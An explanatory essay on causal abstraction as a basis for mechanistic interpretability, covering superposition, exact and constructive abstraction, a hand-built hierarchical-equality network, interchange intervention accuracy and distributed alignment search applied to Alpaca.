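# Using causal abstraction to tell one neural network mechanism from another

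## Why is it hard to say how many mechanisms a network contains?

Causal abstraction describes a complicated system by means of a much simpler causal model. The description is correct if changing a part of the system and changing the corresponding part of the model produce corresponding results. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, propose it as the theoretical foundation of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover the algorithms inside trained neural networks. By its criterion, a mechanism is a part or aspect of a network's computation that plays a distinct causal role in producing the network's behaviour. It is harder to say whether this criterion divides a network into mechanisms in only one way, partly because of how networks store and process information.

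The mechanisms in a neural network are hard to count because the numbers inside it don't show where one mechanism ends and another begins. This is true even though a researcher can read and change every number, which nobody can do with a brain or an economy, and so in one sense already has all the causal facts.

### Neurons, weights and features

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through a series of layers, each made of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, which is a number fixed by training. It then adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and usually applies a simple non-linear function to the total. The examples below use the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation, which changes with the input while the weights stay the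 same. A layer of 50 neurons produces 50 activations, which one can treat as the coordinates of a point in a 50-dimensional activation space.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, for instance that a text mentions a dog. On the usual picture each feature has its own direction in activation space. If f₁ is the strength of feature 1 on a given input and w₁ is its direction, the layer's activations h are the sum

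h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

and a later layer reads a feature back by measuring how far h extends along that feature's direction. Part of the evidence comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers by which language models represent words: start from "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies near "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, cite this result in favour of the picture, but they also admit that a satisfactory definition of a feature is hard to find. If any function of the input qualifies, then an arbitrary mixture of "cat" and "car" is a feature too. If only properties that people understand qualify, the definition excludes anything useful that a network has discovered and people have not. They settle on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and they concede that this is slightly circular.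 Any count of mechanisms that starts from a count of features inherits this looseness.

### Superposition

A space has room for only as many directions at right angles to each other as it has dimensions, so a space with 50 dimensions has room for 50. Networks use superposition to represent more features than a layer has neurons, by giving the features overlapping directions.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with colours. Suppose that a layer has two neurons and must store mixtures of red, green and blue. If red takes one neuron and blue takes the other, the layer can store any purple but no green. If the three colours instead point in three directions, 120 degrees apart, they all fit, but some mixtures become indistinguishable. A dark red, with one third of full red and nothing else, lands on the same point as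 a salmon with full red and two thirds each of green and blue, because the green and blue together cancel two thirds of the red. This ambiguity disappears if no colour ever mixes more than two of the three. Superposition in general relies on the same kind of sparsity, meaning that only a few of the many features are present on any one input.

Elhage and colleagues observed this tradeoff in a small network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five and arranged their directions as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) shows that if two neighbouring features both have strength 1, reading one of them back returns 1.31. The extra 0.31 is interference,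 the error that one feature causes in the readout of another because their directions overlap.

A network can compute in superposition as well as store features in it. This means computing more functions of its features than it has neurons, with the functions sharing neurons and weights. Elhage and colleagues trained an early example, in which 40 neurons had to compute the absolute values of 100 features. Computing each absolute value separately takes two neurons, one for positive inputs and one for negative. When the features were rare enough, every neuron in the trained network helped compute the absolute values of several features.

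### Counting by neuron, by weight or by behaviour

Counting neurons, the most natural proposal, can give the wrong number of mechanisms because several functions can share the same neurons. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) gives what is probably the clearest example. Its network has 50 neurons and must compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, of which about two are active at a time. When trained on the usual squared error, the network handled half of the inputs perfectly and ignored the rest, so it computed as many functions as it had neurons. When trained on the fourth power of its errors (L⁴ loss), which penalises large mistakes more heavily, it computed all 100 functions about equally well. Each input then used between five and seven neurons, and each neuron served between ten and twelve inputs. Counting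 neurons would therefore give 50 mechanisms for 100 functions, even though no neuron belongs to a single function. This is only one small network, and an earlier version of the same set-up turned out not to compute in superposition, so the "likely" in the title should be taken seriously.

A neuron that responds to several features also does not prove that there are more features than neurons. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that if two features are at right angles but their directions do not line up with the neurons, each neuron responds to both features even though the features do not interfere with each other.

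Counting by weight works no better. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a hand-designed network that takes a list of yes-or-no features and computes, for every pair, whether both are present. The obvious design uses one neuron for each pair. In this network, each neuron instead reads a random subset of the features, every one with weight 1, and has a bias of −1, so its activation is positive only if at least two features in its subset are present. Averaging the activations of all the neurons whose subsets contain both members of a pair indicates whether that pair is present. A neuron that reads ten features contributes to 45 pairwise computations, and the weight connecting it to any one feature contributes to nine. Deleting that weight makes those nine computations slightly worse but removes none of them, because other neurons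 contribute to each average.

Networks can also perform the same computation with different weights. If a layer applies no non-linear function, one can rotate its activation space by any angle and build the reverse rotation into the weights that follow. Elhage and colleagues note that this produces an identical model, even though the individual weights have changed.

The remaining option, counting one mechanism for each thing the network can do, may give too high a number because two behaviours may share one computation. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes induction heads, components of language models that look back for an earlier occurrence of the current word and raise the probability of whatever followed it. After "the cat sat on the mat. The cat", such a head favours "sat". One head could complete both a repeated surname and a repeated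 line of verse, which a list of behaviours might count separately.

The opposite mismatch is also possible, because a network may have backup mechanisms for one behaviour. If two components can each produce an answer, disabling either one alone changes nothing, and an experimenter who tests them one at a time could conclude that neither matters. Early experiments that disabled neurons at random found that performance tends to decline gradually as the damage grows. This is equally consistent with a network that has spare copies of a mechanism and one that spreads a single computation over many neurons. Millière and Buckner conclude more generally that records of inputs and outputs give insufficient evidence about the mechanisms in between.

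### Causal roles

Researchers can instead tell mechanisms apart by causal role, meaning what sets a variable's value and what changes downstream when that value changes. Under this approach, a mechanism doesn't need neurons or weights of its own. Two mechanisms can use the same neurons, provided that a researcher can alter one without changing the other.

This rests on the interventionist view of causation, which the philosopher James Woodward developed. X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y; for X to be a direct cause, the change must occur while all other variables stay fixed. Causation has a direction, since intervening on the effect does not change the cause. It also requires more than the presence of information. Millière and Buckner imagine throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with a good enough instrument could work out the word from the ripples,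 but the pond does not use the word. Similarly, a researcher may be able to decode a property from a network's activations even though nothing later in the network depends on it.

An intervention can reveal a role that no single neuron has. In their 50-neuron network, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activation strengths produced by one input and placed them on the neurons that a different input normally uses. They did this for every pair of inputs that use the same number of neurons. The network's strongest output was always the one that corresponds to those neurons, regardless of which input the strengths came from. The role belongs to the set of neurons, even though each neuron in the set also belongs to about ten other sets.

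Researchers use causal models to state such claims exactly. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a function that computes its value from other variables. Running the model means setting the inputs and computing forward until every variable has a value. An intervention replaces a variable's function with a constant, so the variable no longer depends on the others, and everything downstream is recomputed. A neural network is itself a very large causal model, in which the variables are activations and the weights define the functions. Researchers hope to find a small, readable causal model that describes the same computation, and for that they need an exact account of when the small model is correct.

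### Hierarchical equality

Much of the work on this question uses one simple task. The input is a row of four items, and the network must determine whether the left pair and the right pair have the same relation, meaning that the items within each pair match in both pairs or differ in both. The answer is yes for A, A, B, B, where both pairs match, and for A, B, C, D, where neither does. It is no for A, B, C, C, where only the right pair matches. Psychologists have used this hierarchical equality task since the 1980s to study reasoning about relations, according to Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), who train small networks to solve it without error in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. Networks receive the items as numbers. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), a paper on whether causal abstraction is enough for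 mechanistic interpretability, each item is a list of four numbers, so the full input has sixteen.

The task has an obvious solution with three equality gates. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write it as a causal model in which A1 to A4 are the items:

```
A1    A2        A3    A4
  \  /            \  /
   B1              B2
     \            /
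      \          /
       \        /
           C
```

B1 is 1 if the input items A1 and A2 are equal and 0 otherwise. B2 does the same for A3 and A4. The answer, C, is 1 if B1 equals B2 and 0 otherwise. For the input x, x, y, z, only the first pair matches, so B1 is 1, B2 is 0 and C is 0. If we intervene to hold B2 at 1, C becomes 1 even though the items in the second pair still differ, and changing those items no longer affects B2 or C. B2's causal role is to depend only on the second pair and to flip the answer whenever it flips.

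Correct answers cannot show that a network uses the three-gate algorithm, because other algorithms also solve the task perfectly. Geiger, Wu and colleagues consider two of them. One computes only whether the left pair matches and leaves the rest to the final step, while the other only stores the identity of the first item. Neither contains anything like B2. If a network uses the three-gate algorithm, something inside it must play B2's role, and an intervention could show that this is false.

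Interventions may still not settle which model to choose, because the same computation can be described with more than one set of variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard construct a second model of the task with variables D1 and D2 in place of B1 and B2. D1 is 1 if the left pair matches, just like B1. D2 computes the final answer directly from all four items, and C copies D2. Each model's variables can be recovered from the other's, since B2 is 1 exactly when D1 equals D2. On the input A, A, B, C, changing B1 from 1 to 0 changes the answer, but changing D1 from 1 to 0 does nothing, because C depends only on D2. "The left pair matches" is therefore a cause of the answer in the three-gate model but not in the second. Reproducing a change to B1 alone requires changing D1 and D2 together, so whether "the left pair matches" counts as a cause depends on which changes count as interventions on a single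 variable.

Causal roles may divide even a heavily shared computation in only one way. The number of mechanisms would then be a fact about the network that good enough experiments would find. Alternatively, several incompatible divisions may pass the same tests, and the number would then depend partly on which variables and interventions the researcher chose.

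## When is a causal model a correct description of a network?

To say exactly when a small causal model correctly describes a network, we need a way to translate the network's states into the model's states and a way to translate interventions. The answer depends heavily on which translations are allowed, because a loose enough translation makes almost any model correct.

### Exact transformation

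Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, use a voting example from the earlier literature. Ninety-nine people vote on a petition, which passes if more than 49 support it. Each vote depends on two advertisements that the campaign can run and on the voter's own circumstances. A detailed model has one variable for every voter. A simpler model groups the voters into three sets of 33 and includes only the number of yes votes in each set and whether the petition passes.

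Suppose an experimenter forces ten particular members of group 1 to vote yes and the other 23 to vote no. In the simpler model, this corresponds to setting the group's count to 10. The experimenter can either run the detailed model with the forced votes and then count, or run the simpler model with the count set to 10. The simpler model is correct if both methods give the same outcome for every intervention of this kind.

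The routes could disagree if one group 1 member's vote counted double. Forcing that member and nine others to vote yes might pass the petition, while forcing ten ordinary members to vote yes might leave it one vote short. The simpler model represents both interventions as a count of 10 and gives them the same outcome, so it would be wrong about one of them.

Rubenstein and colleagues gave this idea a general form in 2017 under the name exact transformation. Call the detailed, low-level model L and the simpler, high-level model H. A state of a model assigns a value to each of its variables. The definition uses a map τ (tau), which turns states of L into states of H, and a map ω (omega), which turns interventions on L into interventions on H. H is an exact transformation of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

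τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L_i is the low-level model under intervention i, and Run gives the state a model computes. To compute the left side, we intervene on L, run it and translate the result. For the right side, we translate the intervention first and then run H.

Both maps may be partial, so some low-level states and interventions may have no translation. But both must be surjective, meaning that every state of H and every intervention on H under consideration has at least one low-level counterpart. Otherwise H could include claims that we could not test with experiments on L.

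Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues also require interventions on both the causal model and the network to behave like setting a variable to a value. Interventions on different variables must have the same effect in either order, and a later intervention on the same variable must replace the earlier one. Reversing whatever value a variable would have had fails this requirement, because doing it twice restores the original value.

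Exact transformation is still a weak condition, because it does not restrict how τ maps network states to high-level states or which interventions are allowed. Take the three-gate model of hierarchical equality, in which B1 and B2 record whether the left and right pairs match and C records whether B1 equals B2. Suppose the only permitted interventions set the network's input. For every state that an input produces, τ could then compute B1 and B2 directly from the four input items, without using the hidden neurons. (To remain surjective, τ can map states that no input produces to the remaining high-level states.) Any network that solves the task would satisfy the condition, whatever algorithm it used.

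### Constructive abstraction

Constructive abstraction, which Beckers and Halpern introduced in 2019, closes both gaps. It assigns each high-level variable X a group of low-level variables, Π_X, and a map, π_X, that turns the group's values into a value of X. Groups cannot be empty or overlap. Low-level variables that belong to no group have no counterpart in the high-level model. Each π_X must be surjective, so every value of X corresponds to at least one setting of its group.

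The groups and their maps determine both τ and ω. τ translates a state by applying each π_X to its own group. ω translates setting a whole group to certain values into setting X to the value π_X gives for them. H is a constructive abstraction of L if this τ and ω form an exact transformation, where the interventions on H now include setting any of its variables to any value.

Lorenz and Tull restate these definitions in category theory, the mathematics of how processes compose, which brings out a difference between the definitions. An exact transformation may pair interventions one at a time, each with its particular values. A constructive abstraction pairs "set X" with "set the group Π_X" once, and the maps determine which values correspond. So under a constructive abstraction, a researcher cannot choose a different place in the network for each value of X.

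Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that any such alignment of groups and maps amounts to three operations. The first removes the variables that belong to no group, connecting what comes before them directly to what comes after. The second merges each group into a single variable. The third merges the values of each new variable that the high-level model does not distinguish.

Merging values can make an abstraction fail. In one of their examples, X is 0 or 1 and Y is always X + 2. If both values of X become the same high-level value, the high-level version of X no longer determines whether Y is 2 or 3.

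### A network built by hand

The three-gate model is a constructive abstraction of a small network that Geiger, Harding and Icard construct. Each of the four items is either 0 or 1. The network has thirteen variables: the inputs X1 to X4, two layers of four neurons (here U1 to U4 and V1 to V4) and an output Y.

```
U1 = ReLU(X1 − X2)      V1 = ReLU(U1 + U2 − U3 − U4)
U2 = ReLU(X2 − X1)      V2 = ReLU(U3 + U4 − U1 − U2)
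U3 = ReLU(X3 − X4)      V3 = ReLU(U1 + U2)
U4 = ReLU(X4 − X3)      V4 = ReLU(U3 + U4)

Y = ReLU(V1 + V2 − 0.99·V3 − 0.99·V4)
```

If X1 and X2 match, U1 and U2 are both 0. If they differ, one of the two neurons is 1 and the other is 0. Write p for U1 + U2, which is the size of the difference within the left pair, and q for U3 + U4, which is the same for the right pair. V1 and V2 together give the gap between p and q, while V3 and V4 pass on p and q themselves. The output is therefore

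Y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q))

The alignment pairs each input item with its own input neuron. B1 corresponds to the group U1 and U2, and is 1 if their activations are equal and 0 otherwise. B2 corresponds to U3 and U4 in the same way. C corresponds to Y and is 1, meaning "yes", if Y is at most 0. The second layer is the remainder.

The paper gives the last two weights as +0.99, but this must be an error, because its rule for reading the output only works with −0.99. On the input 0, 1, 0, 1, the values in each pair differ, so the answer should be yes. Weights of −0.99 give the required output of 0, while +0.99 gives 1.98, which would mean no. The larger version of this network in Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues also subtracts these terms.

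With 1, 1, 0, 1 as the base input, the left pair matches and the right pair does not, so B1 is 1, B2 is 0 and C is 0. In the network, the first layer is (0, 0, 0, 1), so p is 0 and q is 1. The output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which means no because it is above 0.

Next, run the network on a source input that begins with 1, 0, where U1 and U2 take the values 1 and 0. Copy these two values into the run on the base input and leave everything else in the first layer alone. The first layer becomes (1, 0, 0, 1), p rises to 1 and the output is ReLU(0 − 1.98) = 0, so the answer flips to yes. The three-gate model predicts exactly this: changing B1 from 1 to 0 makes it equal to B2, and C becomes 1. (With the printed weights, the output would go from 1.99 to 1.98 and the answer would not flip.)

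This operation, called an interchange intervention, sets a variable during a run on the base input to the value it has on the source input. There are 16 possible inputs, and one can leave each pair of neurons alone or set it to one of the three patterns that inputs produce, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). That makes 16 × 4 × 4 = 256 experiments. Since p and q are always 0 or 1, these reduce to four cases, and the network and the model agree in all four.

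| p | q | Y | B1 | B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A single successful swap would have been poor evidence. V3 always equals p, so it too records whether the left pair matches, and a researcher might align B1 with V3 instead. On the base input 1, 1, 0, 1, setting V3 to 1 makes the output ReLU(1 − 1.98) = 0 and flips the answer, as the model predicts for B1. But on 1, 1, 1, 1, setting V3 to 1 leaves the answer at yes, while the model predicts no. The swap gives the right result for only one of the four combinations of p and q. V1 and V2 also depend on p, so changing V3 changes only part of the information about the left pair that reaches the rest of the network.

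The rule "B1 is 1 if U1 and U2 are equal" can also fail on patterns that no input produces. If an experimenter forces both neurons to 2, for example, they are equal, but p is 4 and the rest of the network treats the left pair as a mismatch. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues leave the map undefined for such patterns, whereas Beckers and Halpern required it to cover every setting of the group. Lorenz and Tull make the restriction explicit by defining interchange abstraction, which is constructive abstraction that has to hold only for values that the network's inputs produce.

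The restriction also gives the researcher less freedom, because the groups and the input maps determine the other maps. The pattern a group produces on an input must map to the high-level variable's value on that input. If two inputs produce the same pattern but require different high-level values, no such map exists and the proposed alignment is wrong.

Lorenz and Tull propose a stricter relation in which each function of the high-level model, as well as each variable, corresponds to a particular part of the network. To find the neurons involved in computing B1, one traces back from its group to the groups of the variables that B1 depends on. In the stricter versions of the relation, the parts traced for different variables must not overlap. The hand-built network passes, since U1 and U2 take their input directly from X1 and X2, and the second layer is used only to compute C. A network could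 fail, even though B1 and B2 had separate groups, if an earlier layer of shared neurons fed both. Lorenz and Tull leave open how often typical abstractions satisfy this relation, which could be demanding for networks whose computations share neurons.

### Translation and implementation

The hand-built network keeps B1 and B2 on separate neurons because its designers put them there. Training usually does not put variables on separate neurons, as neural network researchers observed in the 1980s. Geiger, Wu and colleagues found no direct constructive abstraction in their trained network for hierarchical equality, but they did find the three-gate model after rotating the activation space of a hidden layer so that the new coordinates were mixtures of the old neurons.

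Such a rotation is a translation, an invertible re-description of a model's variables, so it loses no information. It also determines how the new variables affect each other, because we can convert their values back into the old variables, apply the old functions, and convert the result into the new variables.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues illustrate this with a network that determines whether two inputs are both 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. The inputs 0, 1 produce the activations (0.34, 0.94), and the inputs 1, 1 produce (1.28, 0.60). The output is 1 if

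1.28 × (first neuron) + 0.60 × (second neuron) = 2

where 1.28 and 0.60 are again rounded. This weighted sum undoes the rotation and adds up the two original inputs.

Suppose we want to change only the hidden layer's representation of the first input, from 0 to 1, while the second input remains 1. The output should then be 1, since both inputs would be 1. We can do this by rotating the layer back by 20 degrees, changing the first coordinate from 0 to 1 and rotating forward again. The hidden layer becomes (1.28, 0.60) and the output is 1. This changes both neurons, but only one variable in the rotated coordinates. If we instead copy just the first neuron's activation from the run on 1, 1, the hidden layer becomes (1.28, 0.94), the weighted sum is about 2.20 and the output stays at 0.

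Earlier versions of the theory could not handle variables that overlap in this way, because they only allowed interventions that replace a neuron's function completely. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues extend it to interventions that modify the existing function. They give the example of fixing one digit of a number. If a variable would have been 482, setting its tens digit to 3 gives 432, and the other two digits are still computed as before. Interventions on different digits do not affect each other, and a later intervention on the same digit replaces an earlier one. The digits therefore behave as separate variables even though they belong to a single number. By the same reasoning, one neuron could contain several variables.

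Geiger, Harding and Icard use translation to define when a system implements an algorithm. Given a chosen class of allowed translations, such as all rotations of a layer, a system L implements a model H if some translation in the class turns L into a model of which H is a constructive abstraction. The translation re-describes L's variables before the abstraction groups them.

Lorenz and Tull formalise the same two steps and state two conditions on the re-description. It may not mix the network's inputs with its internal variables, and the new variables may not depend on each other in a circle. The second condition matters because an invertible map can easily introduce circular dependence among variables that had a clear causal order.

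### Networks that are almost right

So far, a single wrong answer has been enough to refute a model. Geiger, Harding and Icard consider a network that implements the three-gate model except that it treats one particular pair of different items as if they matched. By that strict standard, the network implements a modified model in which B2 contains the same mistake. The modified model fits perfectly, but it makes the mistake part of the algorithm. Someone who wants to say that the network misrepresents the pair has to prefer the less accurate model on grounds other than accuracy, perhaps because it is simpler or because the larger system treats the answer as an error and tends to correct it.

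Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues therefore define approximate versions of abstraction. The researcher chooses a measure of how far apart the two sides of the equation are, a probability for each intervention and a way of summarising the results, such as an average. The most common score, interchange intervention accuracy, is how often the outputs agree. These choices also affect whether a causal model counts as a correct description, since an average can hide failures on rare interventions.

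### When two parts of a network realise the same variable

The definitions suggest a way to tell mechanisms apart. Two parts of a network, or of two different networks, realise the same high-level variable if, under all allowed interventions, they depend in the same way on what comes before them and have the same effects on what comes after them. The neurons can differ, so a single neuron in one network and a rotated direction in another can both realise B1. Within the hand-built network, the patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1) both realise the value 0 of B1.

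The hand-built network shows why the criterion needs both halves. V3 depends on the inputs in the same way as B1, but changing V3 has different effects, so researchers who only looked at what a part responds to would confuse V3 with B1. The group U3 and U4 depends on X3 and X4 instead of X1 and X2, but flipping whether the right pair matches always flips the answer, just as flipping B1 does. Researchers who only looked at a part's effects would therefore confuse B2 with B1.

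Geiger, Harding and Icard also conclude that if the inputs already stand for something, such as four faces, a group of neurons with B2's causal role represents whether the last two faces have the same expression. On this view, which philosophers call functionalist, the group represents what it does because of its role in the computation.

The criterion depends on several choices the researcher makes, one of which is the choice of variables. A network becomes a causal model only after someone has decided what its variables are. If the researcher treated U1 to U4 as one variable with four components, for instance, they could not set B1 in that layer without also setting B2. The researcher also chooses the high-level variables, which could be either the pair B1 and B2 or the pair D1 and D2.

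Whether a network passes also depends on which interventions are allowed. If researchers may only choose inputs, every network that gives correct answers passes, but even the hand-built network fails if they may set single neurons to any value. For example, on an input that begins 0, 1, setting U1 to 1 produces the pattern (1, 1), which the network never produces by itself and which corresponds to no value of B1.

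Whether a causal model is correct can depend on the range of inputs. Suppose the items in the hand-built network can be any whole numbers. When both pairs differ, the network should answer yes, and the terms with the weight −0.99 ensure that it does as long as neither difference is more than 199 times the other. But on the input 200, 0, 1, 0, p is 200 and q is 1, so the output is 199 − 198.99 = 0.01 and the network wrongly answers no. With the same weights, then, the three-gate model is correct for whole numbers from 0 to 199 and wrong for a larger range. A researcher who tested only small numbers would miss this error.

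Whether a causal model correctly describes a network also depends on which translations are allowed. A circuit that computes with D1 and D2 has no separate part for B2, so without translation the three-gate model is not a constructive abstraction of it. If every invertible translation is allowed, the same circuit implements the three-gate model, because D1 and D2 together determine B2. Researchers disagree about which translations to allow, and allowing more never reduces the number of models that pass.

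## How is a proposed mechanism tested in a trained network?

The definitions of abstraction cover every permitted intervention, but nobody can run them all outside toy examples. The hand-built network needed only 256 experiments, while a language model accepts more prompts than anyone could try. Researchers therefore sample interventions and measure how well the high-level model fits by the share of them on which it agrees with the network.

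### Interchange interventions as a test

Suppose a researcher believes that certain activations in a trained network play the role of B1, which records whether the left pair matches in the hierarchical equality task. The test goes as follows:

1. Choose a base input and a source input, such as A, A, B, C and D, E, F, F. The left pair matches in the base but not in the source.
2. Run the network on both inputs and record the aligned activations from the source run.
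3. Return to the base run and replace the aligned activations with the recorded ones, leaving the rest of the layer alone.
4. Let the network compute its remaining layers and note its answer.
5. Make the same swap in the high-level model. B1 takes the source's value, 0, while B2 keeps the base's value, also 0, so the model's answer changes from no to yes.
6. Compare the two answers, then repeat with other pairs of inputs.

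Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of tests in which the answers agree:

IIA = (1/|T|) × Σ [τ(L_s(b)) = H_s(b)], summed over all pairs (b, s) in T

T is the set of tested pairs. L_s(b) is the network's output on base b after the swap from source s, and H_s(b) is the high-level model's answer after the corresponding swap. τ turns the network's output into an answer, and the square bracket is 1 if the two sides agree and 0 otherwise. A test can also use a separate source for each of several variables. With two variables and 1,000 inputs, trying every combination of a base and two sources would take a billion tests.

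A score is hard to interpret without knowing what score swapping irrelevant activations would produce. Suppose a network solves hierarchical equality perfectly, and we swap activations that have no effect on its answer. If each pair of items matches half of the time, B1 has the same value in the base and the source in half of the tests. In those tests, the high-level model predicts no change, so the swap passes. In the other half, the model predicts a flip and the swap fails, so the chance level is 0.5. On a task where only 40% of the swaps should change the answer, swapping irrelevant activations would score 0.6.

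### Distributed alignment search

Step 2 requires the researcher to know which activations to record, but a variable rarely has its own neurons in a trained network. In the earlier example, one could undo the 20-degree rotation because the designers had chosen the angle. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a suitable rotation from the network's behaviour.

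The researcher first chooses a layer and decides how many rotated coordinates each high-level variable gets. In a layer of 16 neurons, for instance, B1 might get the first eight and B2 the other eight. These block sizes stay fixed during the search. DAS then multiplies the layer's activations by an orthogonal matrix R, which can rotate or reflect the activation space but preserves all lengths and angles. It does this for the base run and for each source run, copies each variable's block from its source into the base, and reverses the rotation. With two variables, the new activations are

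h_new = Rᵀ(P₀Rh(b) + P₁Rh(s₁) + P₂Rh(s₂))

Here h(b) and h(s₁) are the layer's activations on the base and the first source. P₁ keeps the first variable's block and sets all other coordinates to zero, P₂ does the same for the second variable, and P₀ keeps only the coordinates in neither block. The transpose Rᵀ is also the inverse of R.

The network finishes its run from h_new and assigns a probability to each possible answer. The target answer is the one the high-level model gives under the same swap. The loss is the cross-entropy, which for a single target answer is −log of the probability the network assigns to it. This is about 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and 2.3 for a probability of 0.1. Gradient descent adjusts R to reduce this loss over many base and source inputs. The network's weights and the high-level model stay frozen, so DAS changes only how the layer is described.

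Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied this to a network with three hidden layers, trained on hierarchical equality. They tested the three-gate model and its two rivals, labelled "left pair only" and "first item" in the table below. They compared learned rotations with two neuron-aligned alternatives: the groups of whole neurons nearest to the learned rotation, and the best groups found by searching blocks of adjacent neurons. For the learned rotations, the table gives the best IIA over several layer widths and block sizes.

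| High-level model | Alignment | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pairs | Learned rotation | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Both pairs | Nearest neuron groups | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Both pairs | Neuron search | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Left pair only | Learned rotation | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Left pair only | Nearest neuron groups | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Left pair only | Neuron search | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
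| First item | Learned rotation | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| First item | Nearest neuron groups | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| First item | Neuron search | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

In layer 1, the rotation improves the fit from mediocre to perfect. The scores fall to about chance by layer 3, probably because the network has by then combined the two comparisons into an answer and no longer stores them separately. The "left pair only" model is the three-gate model with B2 left out, so its high score is not evidence against the three-gate model. The hypothesis that the network stores the identity of the first item is a real alternative, but it fails in every case tested.

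These are scores on the data used to learn the rotation, from the best of three runs. The neuron search also cannot have been exhaustive, because the groups nearest to the rotation scored 0.73 and the search scored only 0.60. The search's nine scores also appear in the paper's results for a different network and task, so one of the two sets is probably a copying error.

That other task shows that a variable can be mislabeled even when its IIA is perfect. BERT, an early language model, had to decide whether one sentence implies another that differs from it by a single word. DAS found a subspace that behaved like a variable for whether the first word implies the second, as "dog" implies "mammal". The researchers then learned a second rotation inside that subspace to look for the identity of the first word alone. Swapping this smaller part scored up to 0.98. BERT had stored the two words separately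 in the subspace, and later layers could work out the relation from them. The same check on the equality network scored 0.51, so its B1 is not just a record of the items.

### Four algorithms in Alpaca

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, extended the method from small, specially trained networks to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt gave a price range and an amount, and asked Alpaca to say yes only if the amount lay within the range. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time.

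The researchers wrote four algorithms that each solve the task perfectly. "Left Boundary" has one internal variable for whether the amount is above the lower bound. "Left and Right Boundary" adds a variable for whether it is below the upper bound. "Mid-point Distance" computes the middle of the range and checks whether the amount is close enough to it. "Bracket Identity" stores the whole range as one variable and compares the amount with it at the end.

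Interventions can distinguish these algorithms even when they give the same answers without intervention. Suppose the base input has the range $2 to $6 and the amount $4, and the source input has the range $5 to $9 and the amount $7. The answer to both is yes. If Bracket Identity is right, replacing the base's range with the source's should change the base's answer to no, because $4 is below $5. But activations that store only the results of the two comparisons are the same in both runs, so swapping them would not change the answer.

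DAS fixes block sizes before each search, so in principle it would need a separate search for every size, which is impractical for Alpaca's 4,096-dimensional activations. Wu and colleagues used gradient descent to learn the boundaries between blocks along with the rotation. Each boundary starts out gradual, so a coordinate near it comes partly from the base and partly from the source. The boundaries sharpen during training until each coordinate belongs to only one block. In successful searches, a variable occupied only 5 to 10% of the space.

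| Algorithm | IIA with a random rotation | Best IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Left Boundary | about 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Left and Right Boundary | about 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Mid-point Distance | about 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Bracket Identity | about 0.60 | 0.72 |

The gap is wider after adjusting for chance, because the two lower-scoring algorithms have a higher chance level. On a scale where 0 is the score for a random rotation and 1 is Alpaca's own accuracy, the boundary algorithms score about 1.1 and 1.0, and the others about 0.4 and 0.5. (IIA can exceed task accuracy because a swap sometimes moves the network into a state from which it answers better.) As with hierarchical equality, the two best-scoring algorithms are compatible, since Left Boundary is the other algorithm with one variable left out.

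The researchers searched seven layers at the tokens from the amount onward, so the result applies only there. The price range comes earlier in the prompt, and Alpaca must represent it there in some form. The low score for Bracket Identity therefore suggests that Alpaca does not carry the range forward as a unit.

The alignments also generalized beyond the data they were learned from. A rotation learned on the range $5.49 to $8.49 scored 0.94 on that range and 0.95 on $2.51 to $5.51. When the researchers added irrelevant text before the instruction, or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no", the best IIA was still 0.83. On 1,000 inputs that Alpaca got wrong, the two-boundary model still scored 0.71. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that Alpaca used the same mechanism on these inputs and narrowly missed the right answer.

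Such checks matter because DAS trains on the same kind of agreement that IIA measures, and it may find a subspace that works for the wrong reasons. In a randomly initialised copy of the network, which could not do the task, DAS reached an IIA of up to 0.69, about the same as always giving the most common answer. This alignment dropped to 0 on every robustness check. In the earlier experiments on hierarchical equality, DAS could also raise the score of a random network if its hidden layer was far wider than its input.

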